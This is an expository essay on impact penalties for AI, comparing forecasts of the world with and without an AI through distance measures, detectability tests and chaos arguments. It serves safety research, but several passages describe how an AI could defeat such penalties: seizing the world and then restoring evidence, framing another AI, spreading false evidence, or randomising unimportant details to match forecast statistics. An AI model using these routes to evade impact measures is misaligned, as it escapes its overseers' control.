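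If the two forecasts are over exact worlds, the divergence between them is infinite whatever the AI does. No world is possible both with and without the AI, so the ratio of probabilities always involves a division by zero. The divergence requires the likely worlds in one distribution to be possible in the other, and *The mathematics of reduced impact* rejects it for that reason.

After coarse-graining, the divergence is finite as long as every cell that can occur with the AI on can also occur with it off, and it then has a useful property. For independent questions, the values simply add up. Measured in bits, pushing 100 answers from 50% to 90% gives about 53, and pushing 1,000 gives about 531. The 20 billion harmless traces give 5.8 bits, while pushing all 20 billion answers to 90% gives more than ten billion. The drastic plan therefore stays far above the harmless one however long the list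 is. This fits Armstrong and Levinstein's remark that, unlike u, R has no upper bound. (Their own maximum norm cannot exceed 1.)

The drawback is that the penalty becomes infinite if the forecast given ¬X assigns a cell zero probability and the AI gives it any chance at all, whatever else is true of the plan. Designers could avoid this by having the AI assign every cell at least a small probability, but the penalty would then depend on the minimum they chose.

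Armstrong and Levinstein considered bounded Bregman divergences as a way to avoid infinities, but left open whether they would work. *Decomposing Bregman divergences* (2020) describes how to construct a Bregman divergence from a function whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The divergence between two distributions is how far the graph at one distribution lies above the tangent drawn at the other. The two best-known examples are the squared Euclidean distance and a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

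The squared Euclidean distance is bounded, but it sums the squared gaps between the two forecasts' cells, and for the 100 questions pushed to 90% it comes to about 0.000000002. Any bounded Bregman divergence that sums one term per cell, each computed from the same smooth curve, has the same problem. For the divergence to be bounded, the curve must have a finite slope at zero. The curve is then almost straight near zero and hardly rises above its tangent, so when every cell has a tiny probability the whole sum is tiny, which is the same dilution that affects the maximum norm.

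Total variation belongs to another family, the f-divergences, which depend on the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities. An irrelevant coin toss halves both probabilities and leaves the ratio unchanged, so it does not dilute an f-divergence. *Information Measures* (2014) proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence, a result that *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) calls classical. A designer who wants the properties of both families therefore has to accept a measure that can be infinite, which makes it hard to find a better Bregman divergence. Bounded f-divergences exist, but they always take their maximum value on exact world states, because those never match. With either family, designers still have to choose what to measure.

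### How far outcomes move

All of these measures treat any two distinct cells as equally different, whether they disagree about one measurement or a billion. This fits Armstrong's rule that normal readings, however many, must not outweigh the one that reveals misbehaviour. The sum he used in 2012 satisfies this rule, but the maximum norm in the 2015 paper does not, because on a long list even a complete change in one answer barely changes the probability of any one cell.

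The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. If each forecast is pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape the first forecast into the second, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels. Suppose a hurricane is certain to strike one place, and the AI diverts it to another. If the two places fall into separate bins, the total variation distance is 1 whether they are 10 or 1,000 kilometres apart, while the Wasserstein distance is the number of kilometres between them.

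Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, applied this distance to forecasts with and without an agent. SafeLife is a set of test levels for AI agents based on Conway's Game of Life. Because the patterns on the board can be chaotic or random, Wainwright and Eckersley compared distributions of boards rather than single boards. They ran each version for 1,000 further steps, worked out how often each square held each kind of object, and calculated the distance between the two sets of averages. Moving an object a short way adds little to this distance, and moving it further never adds more than 1, which is also the amount added by creating an object. Two chaotic regions with similar densities are close together by this measure, as the low-impact proposal requires.

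This method has two limitations that would also matter for a penalty. First, a finite sample never reproduces a distribution exactly, so two random boards that no agent has touched still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing objects. This error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Second, the method averages each square separately, so it cannot distinguish a board whose squares blink independently from one whose squares blink in unison.

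The Wasserstein distance does not by itself correct for chaos. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses it in SafeLife to compare the final board with the single board that would have resulted without the agent. This still compares single world states, so if the agent disturbed a chaotic pattern, the resulting difference would count in full.

For the yes/no questions, let the distance between two worlds be the share of answers on which they differ. The table applies five measures to four cases:

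- the AI pushes 100 answers from 50% to 90%;
- it leaves traces of 0.001 percentage points on 20 billion answers;
- it makes 100 coins always agree;
- it fixes one answer out of 20 billion.

| Measure | 100 answers pushed | 20 billion traces | 100 coins agree | One answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap for a cell | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Total variation | almost 1 | 0.84 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
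| Largest single shift | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler, from on to off (bits) | 53 | 5.8 | 99 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.46 | almost 0 |

A good penalty would be small for the traces and large for the other three cases, but none of the five measures meets both conditions. Wasserstein comes close, but it fails Armstrong's rule about the single deviating measurement, because one answer is a tiny share of 20 billion. Adding the largest single shift to the Wasserstein distance would put all four cases in a sensible order. But if the AI made only 100 coins in a list of 20 billion agree with one another, the single shifts would be 0 and the sum would be only about 0.000000002, although the total variation distance would again be almost 1.

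Other measures would face the same difficulty as these five formulas. The traces make the joint forecasts differ enough that an observer with all the data could detect the AI 92% of the time, so a measure that responds to every change in the joint forecast has to count them. Ignoring the traces means ignoring some joint patterns, and the AI may find a harmful plan whose effects appear only in those patterns.

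### A fixed set of tests

Designers could instead choose which differences count by picking a set of functions that each give every world a score between 0 and 1. They would compare each function's average score under the two forecasts and take the largest difference. Several of the measures above are special cases. If there is one function for each cell, scoring 1 for worlds in that cell and 0 for all others, the result is the maximum norm. If there is one such function for every possible event, the result is total variation. The Wasserstein distance has no 0-to-1 limit and uses all functions whose scores for any two worlds differ by no more than the distance between them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a version that uses a large set of utility functions.

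Such a set can leave out the tests that pool harmless traces. With the 20 billion traces, the share of "yes" answers rises by only 0.00001 on average, but the chance that more than half the answers are "yes" rises from 50% to 99.8%. The designers would therefore have to exclude sharp thresholds of this kind, even though people care about some of them, such as whether more than half the votes in an election go one way.

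A fixed set of functions can also miss many changes. A million functions constrain only a million averages, but 100 yes/no questions already produce about 10³⁰ cells, so the AI could in principle shift probability among them in countless ways without changing any of those averages. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the AI could cause a harmful shift of this kind.

### The maximum over time

The penalty also depends on when the AI compares the forecasts. Armstrong worried that an AI might seize the world with nanotechnology and then rearrange things to lower the penalty. So he wanted to measure the gap at every moment and use the highest value, so that the seizure would still count whatever the AI did afterwards.

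Suppose the AI takes over in the first year of a century, when the gap is 0.9, and then restores the measurements so that the gap is 0.01 for the remaining 99 years. A comparison at the end gives 0.01, the average over the century is about 0.02, and the maximum is 0.9. With total variation, designers can get the same protection as the maximum gives by putting dated readings for the whole century on one list. The distance between the complete histories is at least as large as the distance on any one date, because looking at a single date merges cells.

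One reader objected that the world in a hundred million years will look very different even if all goes well, because people will have used the AI for something. The maximum would then be very high whatever the AI did. The reader suggested weighting deviations at time t by e⁻ᵗ, so that later ones count less. But the AI could then wait until the penalty was too small to deter it. If μ = 1 and the AI would gain only 0.001 of a point from a takeover, the penalty would deter it at first, but with t counted in years, even the largest possible penalty falls below 0.001 after seven years.

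Taking the maximum can leave later deviations unpenalized. If the news of a successful test moves share prices predictably and the gap reaches 0.5 for a day, every later deviation of up to 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty. Adding up the gaps over time would penalize those later deviations, but it would also penalize a brief seizure of power less than a small, lasting change.

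## Detectability, informativeness and shape as alternative tests

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe three ways to compare the two forecasts without sorting worlds by a list of measurements. Designers could look at how easily someone in the future could detect that the AI had run, how much learning that it is running changes the expected value of the future, or the overall shape of the forecasts.

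### Evidence in a slice of the future

Suppose someone lived in London in the 19th century and no record of them remains. Given a partial description of this person and all of today's evidence, nobody could say whether they existed. Armstrong and Levinstein treat this person's existence as a clear case of low impact. The description must not be too specific, though. Nobody can say whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but only because nobody knows how many hairs he had.

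*Reduced impact AI* turns this idea into a penalty. Armstrong imagines a slice of the future, about a metre thick, made up of every point 50 years from now. Nothing can get from the present to a time 60 years ahead without crossing it. Let S be the positions and velocities of all the particles in the slice, with some error in each. An ideal reasoner P, with almost unlimited time and memory, receives S and the background knowledge B from before the switch event. It then computes the likelihood ratio

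P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B).

A ratio of 100 means that the data are 100 times as probable if the AI ran as they are if it did not. A ratio near 1 means little evidence either way. Nobody builds P or collects the data. The AI uses its own limited estimator, P′, to estimate the average ratio P would give, and subtracts a multiple of this from its goal score.

The AI works in a private room. After an hour, the designers overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously, so the AI can leave no trace if it chooses to. If leaving no trace were its only goal, it would try to imitate its own non-existence, which Armstrong calls "a very complicated way of doing nothing". But some useful work might escape detection. For example, if a steady stream of paperclips passes through the room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI could add a few without leaving evidence that would last 50 years.

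### What the expected ratio measures

Let p be the probability of a particular set of data given X, and q its probability given ¬X. The AI is running, so it averages the ratio p/q over the data that could arise given X, using p as the weight. It would therefore minimise Σ p²/q, where the sum is over all possible sets of data.

Statisticians define the chi-squared divergence, χ², as Σ (p − q)²/q. Multiplying out the square gives Σ p²/q − 2Σ p + Σ q. The p's add up to 1 and so do the q's, so this equals Σ p²/q − 1. Therefore

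expected ratio given X = 1 + χ².

Since χ² is never negative, the expected ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two forecasts are identical. The AI therefore cannot expect to gain by planting evidence that it never existed. The average has to be over worlds given X, because over worlds given ¬X it would be Σ q × (p/q) = Σ p, which is 1 whatever the AI does, as long as the AI produces no data that would be impossible without it.

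The expected ratio is very sensitive to rare events. Suppose an event has a 1 in 100,000 chance with the AI on and a 1 in 10¹² chance with it off. This event alone adds 100 to the expected ratio, although the reasoner would almost never see it and the total variation distance is only about 0.00001. This sensitivity might be useful if the event is a catastrophe, but a harmless event with the same probabilities would get the same penalty.

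Harmless traces also add up here, because the expected ratios for independent questions multiply. If the AI raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 90%, the expected ratio is 1.64 for one question and about 3 × 10²¹ for 100. If it raises the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, the expected ratio is about 3,000 for 20 billion questions and about 5 × 10³⁴ for 200 billion. A slice containing every particle would hold far more data than 200 billion yes-or-no answers.

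### How much data the reasoner needs

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a reasoner with all the data might always detect the AI, however little it did. They propose giving the reasoner the data a bit at a time. Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a share ρ of the data, where ρ runs from 0 to 1, and let b be the background knowledge. Then

R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g^ρ|X,b) / P(g^ρ|¬X,b)] > 10 or E′[P(g^ρ|¬X,b) / P(g^ρ|X,b)] > 10,

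where E′ is the AI's own estimate of the average. They describe the threshold of 10 as somewhat arbitrary. By the identity above, the first condition means that χ² for the sample exceeds 9. The second condition has no effect if the AI averages over worlds given X, because the inverse ratio then averages to at most 1. To make it useful, the AI would have to average over worlds given ¬X.

As written, R also gets smaller as the AI's impact grows, so it would not work as a penalty. An AI that transforms the world can be detected from a tiny sample, so its R is close to 0, and subtracting μR would penalise it less than an AI that changes little. Designers could use 1/R instead, and set the penalty to 0 if even the full data do not pass the threshold.

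That correction ranks the earlier examples sensibly. On a list of 20 billion questions, an AI that pushes every answer to 90% passes the threshold after five answers, so 1/R is 4 billion. The harmless traces pass it after about 5.8 billion answers, or 29% of the data, so 1/R is about 3.5. If the AI makes 100 coins in the list always agree, the reasoner needs about 3% of the data, so 1/R is about 33. But on a list of 200 billion questions, the harmless traces would also need only about 3% of the data, and 1/R would no longer distinguish the coins from them.

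The threshold creates a different weakness. In the comments under *Reduced impact AI*, a reader asked whether the AI could convince the ideal reasoner that a similar AI from another project was responsible for its actions. Suppose that, with the AI off, there is a 20% chance that another project's AI takes over within 50 years and leaves exactly the same kind of data. A takeover by the first AI would make those data at most five times as probable. The ratio would never reach the threshold of 10, so the penalty would be 0, even though the total variation distance would be 0.8. Designers could lower the threshold, but harmless traces would then pass it more easily.

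### A comparison with a program computing digits of e

In 2014, Armstrong published another version, developed with Yudkowsky. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One computes the digits of the mathematical constant e until someone deletes the program, and the other runs an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Each computer has a random switch like the one described earlier. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence samples data about the universe at random until it reaches a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 about whether each machine was on. The AI counts as low-impact if the superintelligence should need as much evidence to settle the question for the AI as for the digits program.

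This means the designers don't have to decide how small a trace is small enough. Even the digits program gives off some radiation, so requiring no evidence at all would be too strict. Missing iron in planetary crusts or light from vast factories would reveal an AI that had filled the universe with paperclips long before anyone could tell whether the other computer had been on.

The obvious failure, according to Armstrong, is that the AI could take over, find out whether the digits program had run, and spread that information across the universe along with its paperclips. Evidence about the two machines would then be equally easy to find, so the AI would pass the test. He tentatively suggests counting only evidence about the digits program that is not also evidence about the AI. This would exclude a message that only a rampant AI could have spread. But the AI might arrange for people to preserve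 a record of the digits program in a way they could easily have chosen themselves. The record would make the program easier to detect while revealing little about the AI, which would allow the AI a larger impact.

### Acting for 49 years and restoring the scene

If a test checks only a single time slice, the AI can do as it likes beforehand, provided it can clean up in time. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* objected that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the region to the state it would have had without the AI.

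Armstrong replied that the AI would have to hide those 49 years from an intelligence greater than itself. It would have to put materials back where they would have been, recreate half a century of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories. It would also have to overtake light that had already left the Earth and replace it with a false picture. It might catch the light with mirrors around the solar system, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. He suggested making the data more precise further from the Earth, where restoration would be hardest.

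The reader agreed that hiding 49 years of very different history would be hard, but imagined the AI letting the comet it was supposed to destroy break up into a dust cloud that would screen the Earth from the rest of the universe. The region the AI had to restore would then be much smaller. The reader also proposed a second slice at 60 years, to catch anything the AI had set up to happen after the first inspection. Armstrong liked this and suggested using the whole interval between the two slices.

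A slice that began an hour after the AI started, as the reader later proposed, would leave much less time for misconduct, but the 50-year delay is meant to let the traces of harmless work in the room disappear. Armstrong said the slice could come sooner if the room had a more destructive ending, but he had wanted to avoid the bombs of his earlier thought experiment. Inspecting every moment, as he had proposed in 2012, would also pick up the harmless traces, which are strongest at the start.

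### What chaos does to detectability

In a deterministic universe, the ideal reasoner could use a perfect record of the slice to run the laws of physics backwards and see whether the AI had been on. Armstrong therefore relies on errors in the data, and he thinks small ones would be enough to prevent this. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, chaos theory can show that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence that starts with a small amount of uncertainty. Errors also grow when a reasoner calculates backwards through a chaotic process, which would make it harder to tell whether the AI had been on.

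One reader worried that the amount of noise had to be exactly right. With too much, the AI could take over unnoticed, and with too little, the reasoner would detect it whatever it did. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would work. Fifty years later, the AI's work in the room would be hard to detect even with minimal noise, while a dangerous expansion would be easy to detect even with a lot of noise, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. Too little noise would make the AI do nothing.

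But chaos makes this test harsher when the ideal reasoner can follow a process that the AI cannot. In the hurricane example, a reasoner with precise enough background knowledge might calculate that the hurricane will hit the third of the ten places if the AI runs and the seventh if it doesn't. The AI would not know which places these were, but it would know that the reasoner could tell the two cases apart, so it would expect an enormous ratio. Armstrong warned in 2012 against this mistake of estimating the difference directly. The AI's limited perspective gives no protection here, although he argued that it would make even an all-knowing reasoner harmless. Information drops out of the penalty only if the reasoner can't get it either.

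### Whether the switch changes the value of the future

Someone who plays against the chess computer Deep Blue cannot predict its moves but knows it will win. *The mathematics of reduced impact* uses this example to argue that an unrestrained superintelligence's goal would be the most important fact about the future, and that it would hardly matter who became the next president. But people should learn little about anything they care about from knowing that a low-impact AI is running.

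Armstrong and Levinstein measure this with the large set of utility functions mentioned earlier. In slightly simplified notation, their penalty is

R = max over u′ and A of |E(u′|A, X) − E(u′|A, ¬X)|,

where u′ is any function in the set and A is any selection from a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. Suppose one function scores 1 if the Amazon rainforest survives the century and 0 if it does not. If its chance of survival is 70% with the AI off and 40% with it on, the gap is 0.3. The functions need a common scale, such as 0 to 1, because otherwise multiplying a function by ten would multiply its gap by ten as well.

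Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking the AI, or another superintelligence, to select a class of functions likely to include everything humans may care about. They would add various others in case of unforeseen weaknesses, and exclude any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. This would be closer to human concerns than measuring air pressure or the rotation of Io, but designers would have to trust whichever system selected the functions.

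Excluding functions that mention the switch may not be enough. A function that favours warm air in the computer room does not mention the AI, but like the AI's electricity consumption, it tracks almost perfectly whether the AI is on. A participant in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, feared that measures based on random utility functions would mostly respond to heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. They thought the problem might shrink if the AI could not perceive such details. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the main concern would be the heat, which the AI can predict.

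Comparing averages can also miss a gamble. Suppose a function scores the world's prosperity, which would be 0.5 without the AI. If the AI makes prosperity either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average stays at 0.5. The gamble would show up in a second function that scores 1 when prosperity is at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise, because its average would fall from 1 to 0.5. The set therefore needs functions that treat risk differently.

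If A is empty, a chaotic change in a hurricane's path adds nothing to R, because the AI expects the same average damage whether it is on or off. But the formula uses whichever set of facts A makes the gap largest. In the breakfast example, A could include the facts that the other votes are tied, that the AI will serve apricots if it is on, and that the voter will choose Alice after apricots and Bob after biscuits. Given these facts, whether the AI is on decides the election, so a function that depends only on who wins has a gap of 1. The AI need not know these facts or think them likely. Designers could avoid this problem by leaving A empty or by averaging over facts that the AI might realistically learn.

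Another test would compare the switch with other facts and require that it not stand out. In 2012, Armstrong had no clear way to measure a fact's importance. One more cat video adds little after twenty trillion others, so the switch could easily seem important beside such repetitive evidence. But if the AI removes the repetition, every remaining bit seems about equally informative. Armstrong hoped that the AI's limited view would help with this. For example, if someone is about to remove the partition between two compartments of gas, the average pressure is worth knowing but the separate pressures are not.

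Armstrong thought it more promising to ask whether the AI changes which facts matter. Without a powerful AI, the name of the next president matters more than whether a complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. With an AI that wanted to take over this year, the second fact would presumably matter more. To escape a penalty on such changes, the AI would have to take over using only facts that were going to be important anyway, and in the right proportions. Armstrong considered this an immense challenge even for a superintelligence, but he did not give a formula for the penalty.

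### The shape of the forecasts

Designers could also ignore which worlds are likely and compare only how the probability is spread, since a powerful unconstrained AI should leave a much narrower range of futures. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing means, variances, peaks and similar descriptors. They give no formula for R, but a simple one would be

R = max over k of |dₖ(P given X) − dₖ(P given ¬X)|,

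where each dₖ is one descriptor on a suitable scale. No world has to be possible in both forecasts, so the mismatch between worlds with and without a running AI does not matter. But means and variances depend on how the designers measure distance between worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein would like the descriptors to agree for a wide variety of natural measures.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* includes a related test based on description length. The two forecasts should be about equally complicated, and describing one given the other should take only a short addition. But the shortest addition might be the AI's source code plus the fact that it is on, and the length of that would not measure impact. Armstrong suggests requiring the addition to be much shorter than the source code, discarding some detail from the forecasts if necessary.

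The main weakness of shape, which Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, is that the AI might produce a forecast with the right formal features while devoting the world to its own goal. It could easily match a few descriptors. Suppose that, without the AI, next year's average temperature somewhere follows a bell curve with a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. An AI that controls the climate could choose 14 or 16 degrees by tossing a coin, and the mean and standard deviation would be the same. The distribution would then have two peaks instead of one, but the AI could avoid this difference by drawing the temperature at random from the original curve.

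It could do the same with the rest of the world by randomising whatever its goal leaves open. If an AI covers the planet in paperclips and chooses the colour of each of 100 batches by tossing a coin, there are about 10³⁰ equally likely futures, all full of paperclips and differing only in colour. The forecast is spread out only over details that don't matter to people, but a descriptor that ignores what the worlds contain cannot distinguish this from a spread over things that do. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a sufficiently robust set of descriptors would solve this problem, but do not propose one.

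A shape test allows chaotic divergence, because it doesn't matter which storms form as long as the uncertainty about them looks the same. It also allows some deliberate harm. If a hurricane was certain to hit an empty coast and the AI diverts it to a city, the forecast has a single peak in both cases. Chaotic uncertainty can also make a takeover hard to detect. Suppose the weather contributes a billion bits of uncertainty to the forecast and human affairs contribute a million. An AI that fixed every human decision but left the weather alone would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

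## Why chaos makes coarse forecasts agree

A distribution comparison lets harmless acts through only if the forecasts with and without the AI remain nearly the same despite chaotic divergence. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he objected that even a sneeze, or a transistor that fires differently, will "still radiate out to larger and larger effects". Putting the AI in a box and later destroying the contents would not help, because heat and radiation from its circuits would already have escaped. Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes about the future, and that moving a few electrons hardly changes those beliefs. The long argument that followed was largely about the mathematical question of how much changing one of many random inputs to a chaotic process alters the probability of each outcome.

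### A hurricane decided by a thousand switches

Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the exclusive or (XOR) of a million yes/no events, which means the hurricane happens only if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event reverses whether the hurricane happens, so this is an extreme model of the butterfly effect.

Suppose there are 1,000 events outside the AI's control, and the AI guesses the outcome of each. Each guess has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The AI controls one further event, such as whether its cooling fan comes on. It can use its guesses to predict whether a hurricane will strike if the fan stays off. Two wrong guesses cancel out, so this prediction is right whenever the number of wrong guesses is even.

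With one uncertain event, the prediction is right 99% of the time. If the AI predicts a hurricane, turning on the fan lowers the probability of a hurricane from 0.99 to 0.01, a shift of 0.98. With two uncertain events, the chance of an even number of mistakes is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. Turning on the fan then lowers the probability of a hurricane from 0.9802 to 0.0198, a shift of 0.9604, which is 0.98². Each additional event multiplies the shift by 0.98.

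With 100 uncertain events, the shift is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,000, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The fan still determines whether the hurricane happens, and the AI is still 99% sure of each event, but its forecasts with the fan on and off are practically identical. If the AI could do no better than a coin toss on just one of the events, the shift would be exactly zero, however well it knew the rest.

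Better knowledge can restore the shift. If each guess had a 99.99% chance of being right, the fan would move the probability by 82 percentage points with 1,000 events. With a million events, the same accuracy would shift it by only about 10⁻⁸⁷. Christiano's argument relied on real weather having an astronomical number of independent influences.

Hurricanes don't follow the XOR rule exactly, but Christiano said a little Fourier analysis could weaken that assumption, provided the outcome is sensitive enough to many different inputs. Any yes/no rule can be written as a weighted sum of XORs over different groups of inputs. Uncertainty multiplies each group's contribution by 0.98 for every uncertain event in the group, so only small groups still matter much.

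Small groups matter in majority voting. If 1,000 people vote by tossing coins and the AI controls one more vote, that vote decides the result only when the others tie, which happens about 2.5% of the time. A deciding vote always helps the AI's chosen candidate, so that candidate's chance of winning rises by about 2.5 percentage points. By contrast, the fan changes the outcome every time but barely moves the forecast, because whether it causes or prevents a hurricane depends on all the other events. For many other influences to hide a small effect from the forecast, the direction of that effect must therefore also be unpredictable.

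### Whether the probability of a hurricane changed

Christiano said that his sneeze might be causally connected to a hurricane without changing the total probability of a hurricane. Another reader answered, "This just isn't true." In the case they were discussing, the hurricane would happen only if he didn't sneeze. The reader added that a "background probability" reflects only someone's ignorance of what will happen.

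Christiano pointed out that the penalty is supposed to depend on the AI's ignorance. He also thought the argument would hold even if the AI were not ignorant, provided the inputs included random quantum events. If quantum events decided tomorrow's coin toss, even an all-knowing person could not significantly change the odds by what they did today.

He appealed to Yao's XOR lemma to cover a universe with no real randomness. Roughly, the lemma says that if every efficient program often fails to predict each of many independent events, no efficient program can predict their XOR much better than by guessing. The AI might then have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it. The lemma shows how a small difficulty in predicting each input can grow into near-total uncertainty about the result, but it does not establish that the weather is hard to predict in this way.

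Christiano had said that learning about one input is informative only for someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. The reader corrected this, noting that anyone with any information at all about every other input still sees a shift above zero. Christiano answered that the shift falls exponentially and that distinguishing 2 to the power of minus a billion from zero "seems pedantic". The reader accepted the exponential fall. Their disagreement was more about whether a penalty should depend on what an act causes or on what the AI can forecast than about the arithmetic. The reader's next example, in which the AI foresees how people will use its answer, does not involve chaos.

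### Mixing in the doubling map

The XOR model leaves out time, but the doubling map, one of the simplest chaotic processes, shows how two forecasts come to agree step by step. Each step doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 doubles to 1.2 and becomes 0.2. A tiny difference between two starting numbers doubles at each step until it is as large as it can be.

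Suppose x starts between 0.3000 and 0.3001 if the AI is off, and between 0.7000 and 0.7001 if it is on, with every value in each range equally likely. The AI forecasts which of ten equal bins x will fall in.

| Steps | Length of each range before it wraps round | Chance that a point from each range falls in a different bin | Total variation distance between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
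| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

After 20 steps, each range has stretched to a length of about 104.9, so it wraps 104 times around the space between 0 and 1, with some left over. It therefore covers every part of every bin either 104 or 105 times, which gives each bin a probability between 9.9% and 10.02% in both forecasts. Mathematicians call a process mixing if it spreads any starting range over all the bins like this, in proportions that don't depend on where the range started. Christiano made the same point when he said that a chaotic system with enough randomness going in settles into an equilibrium distribution. He added that even quite large changes don't disturb the equilibrium, which fits the example here, where the two starting ranges are far apart.

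The third column compares single worlds, and it settles at 0.9, as it did for the hurricane that could strike ten places. Naiff and Goel call this difficulty the "world model problem". In their example, lifting a finger affects the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different child is born. They too want only predictable impact to count, but their illustrative formula averages the distances between individual outcomes, so it would behave like the third column. A forecast of the number of births could stay the same even if every child were different, but if that number varied chaotically, the average distance between individual outcomes would still be large.

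The heat from a computer is a much smaller disturbance than a jump from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose it shifts the starting range by a ten-millionth, so that the range runs from 0.3000001 to 0.3001001. The old and new ranges share 99.9% of their length. The shared part leads to the same outcomes in both forecasts, so the total variation distance can't exceed 0.001, however many steps follow. The forecasts therefore nearly agree even before mixing if the disturbance is small compared with the AI's uncertainty about the starting point.

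Greater precision delays mixing only briefly, because the AI must double its precision to forecast one step further. In binary, each step of the map moves all the digits of x one place to the left and drops the first. An AI that knows the start to within 0.0001 knows roughly the first 13 binary digits. After 13 steps those digits are gone, and the position of x depends on digits the AI never knew. If the AI knew the start 100,000 times more precisely, it would know about 17 more digits, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000, and its forecasts would converge about 17 steps later.

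### Exact distributions stay apart

The doubling map throws away a digit at each step, but the basic laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, are reversible and lose no information this way. If two different exact states can never lead to the same later state, the total variation distance between two exact distributions never changes.

Under reversible laws, each event on Friday, such as a storm over Dhaka, follows from exactly one set of today's states, so its probability equals the probability of that set today. The two forecasts therefore disagree about Friday exactly as much as they disagree about today, and if they don't overlap today, they won't overlap at any later time.

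The baker's map makes the doubling map reversible by adding a second number, y. At each step, the first binary digit of x moves to the front of y instead of disappearing. The forecasts for x over ten bins still converge exactly as before, but y contains a record of the start. After 20 steps, dividing y into 1,024 bins would be enough to tell the two starting ranges apart with certainty. Each further step pushes the record one digit deeper and doubles the number of bins required.

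So only the summaries of the two distributions converge, and designers need coarse-graining even if they leave the AI itself out of the description. A finer summary takes longer to converge. In the baker's map, a record of y that is 1,000 times finer takes about ten more steps to lose its information about the start. Designers who add measurements to catch more kinds of misbehaviour may therefore have to allow more time for harmless disturbances to disappear.

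Christiano put a similar idea in terms of quantum mechanics. He proposed using the trace distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two quantum states give to any measurement result. It is the quantum counterpart of total variation. He would also "trace out" the inside of the box, which means averaging over everything that might be happening there, so that the description covers only the outside. He thought there would then be no butterfly effect, though he was "not super confident".

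The mathematics supports part of this. Averaging over the box removes the running computer from the comparison, which would otherwise keep the distance at its maximum. If the box then stops affecting its surroundings, the outside evolves by reversible laws and the distance cannot grow. If heat and radiation have by then changed the outside state by a trace distance of 0.001, the probability of any result from a later hurricane measurement can differ by at most 0.001.

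But the trace distance outside the box cannot shrink either. If the box has leaked enough for ideal instruments to detect, the distance will start high and stay high unless the outside is described more coarsely. Its starting value depends on the size of the leak compared with the existing uncertainty about the surroundings, as with the small shift in the doubling map. Many tiny leaks can also add up, like the harmless traces spread over 20 billion questions. Christiano's argument is more secure when it compares the probabilities of particular measurements, as it does in Armstrong's post.

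### Climates that start a hundred-trillionth of a degree apart

Climate scientists rely on the same convergence when they run one model many times from almost identical starting points. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes 30 simulations of the global climate up to 2100. The first began in 1850, and the other 29 branched off from it on 1 January 1920. For 28 of those, the scientists changed the initial air temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, roughly the size of the computer's rounding errors. The remaining one started with ocean temperatures shifted by one day. All 30 used the same model and the same greenhouse gas concentrations, which were historical until 2005 and then followed a high-emissions scenario.

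Within weeks, the simulated atmosphere no longer reflected its starting conditions, and each simulation had different weather. Yet in every simulation the planet warmed by about 5 degrees by 2100, with a spread of only 0.4 degrees. The scientists later extended the project to 40 simulations, which give UCAR's *40 Earths* its title.

The rounding errors are analogous to the warm air from the AI's computer. They made the weather different in every simulation, but a new set of random errors should produce the same overall forecast, apart from sampling noise.

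Changing greenhouse gas levels does alter the forecast. Kay and colleagues also used the model to simulate more than 1,000 years under 1850 conditions. In that run, 20-year trends in global temperature were centred on zero and ranged from about −0.2 to +0.2 degrees per decade. In the simulations of 1990 to 2009, every 20-year trend was upwards. Most ten-year trends were upwards but some were not, so the effect of the gases was harder to see over the shorter period.

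The ensemble is too small to measure precisely how closely two forecasts agree. If half of 30 simulations have a wet summer, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 9 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,500 simulations, and each simulation took about three weeks on a supercomputer. The project supports the claim that tiny disturbances have little effect on coarse forecasts, but it could not detect a difference of one part in a thousand.

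Past conditions also affect some parts of the climate system for longer than they affect the air. According to Kay and colleagues, these effects last weeks to years in land and sea ice, while the deep ocean can take several thousand years to adjust. All 30 simulations started with essentially the same ocean, so they don't test how long two different oceans would take to give similar forecasts. An AI that altered the deep ocean might leave a predictable difference for centuries, and the penalty should count it.

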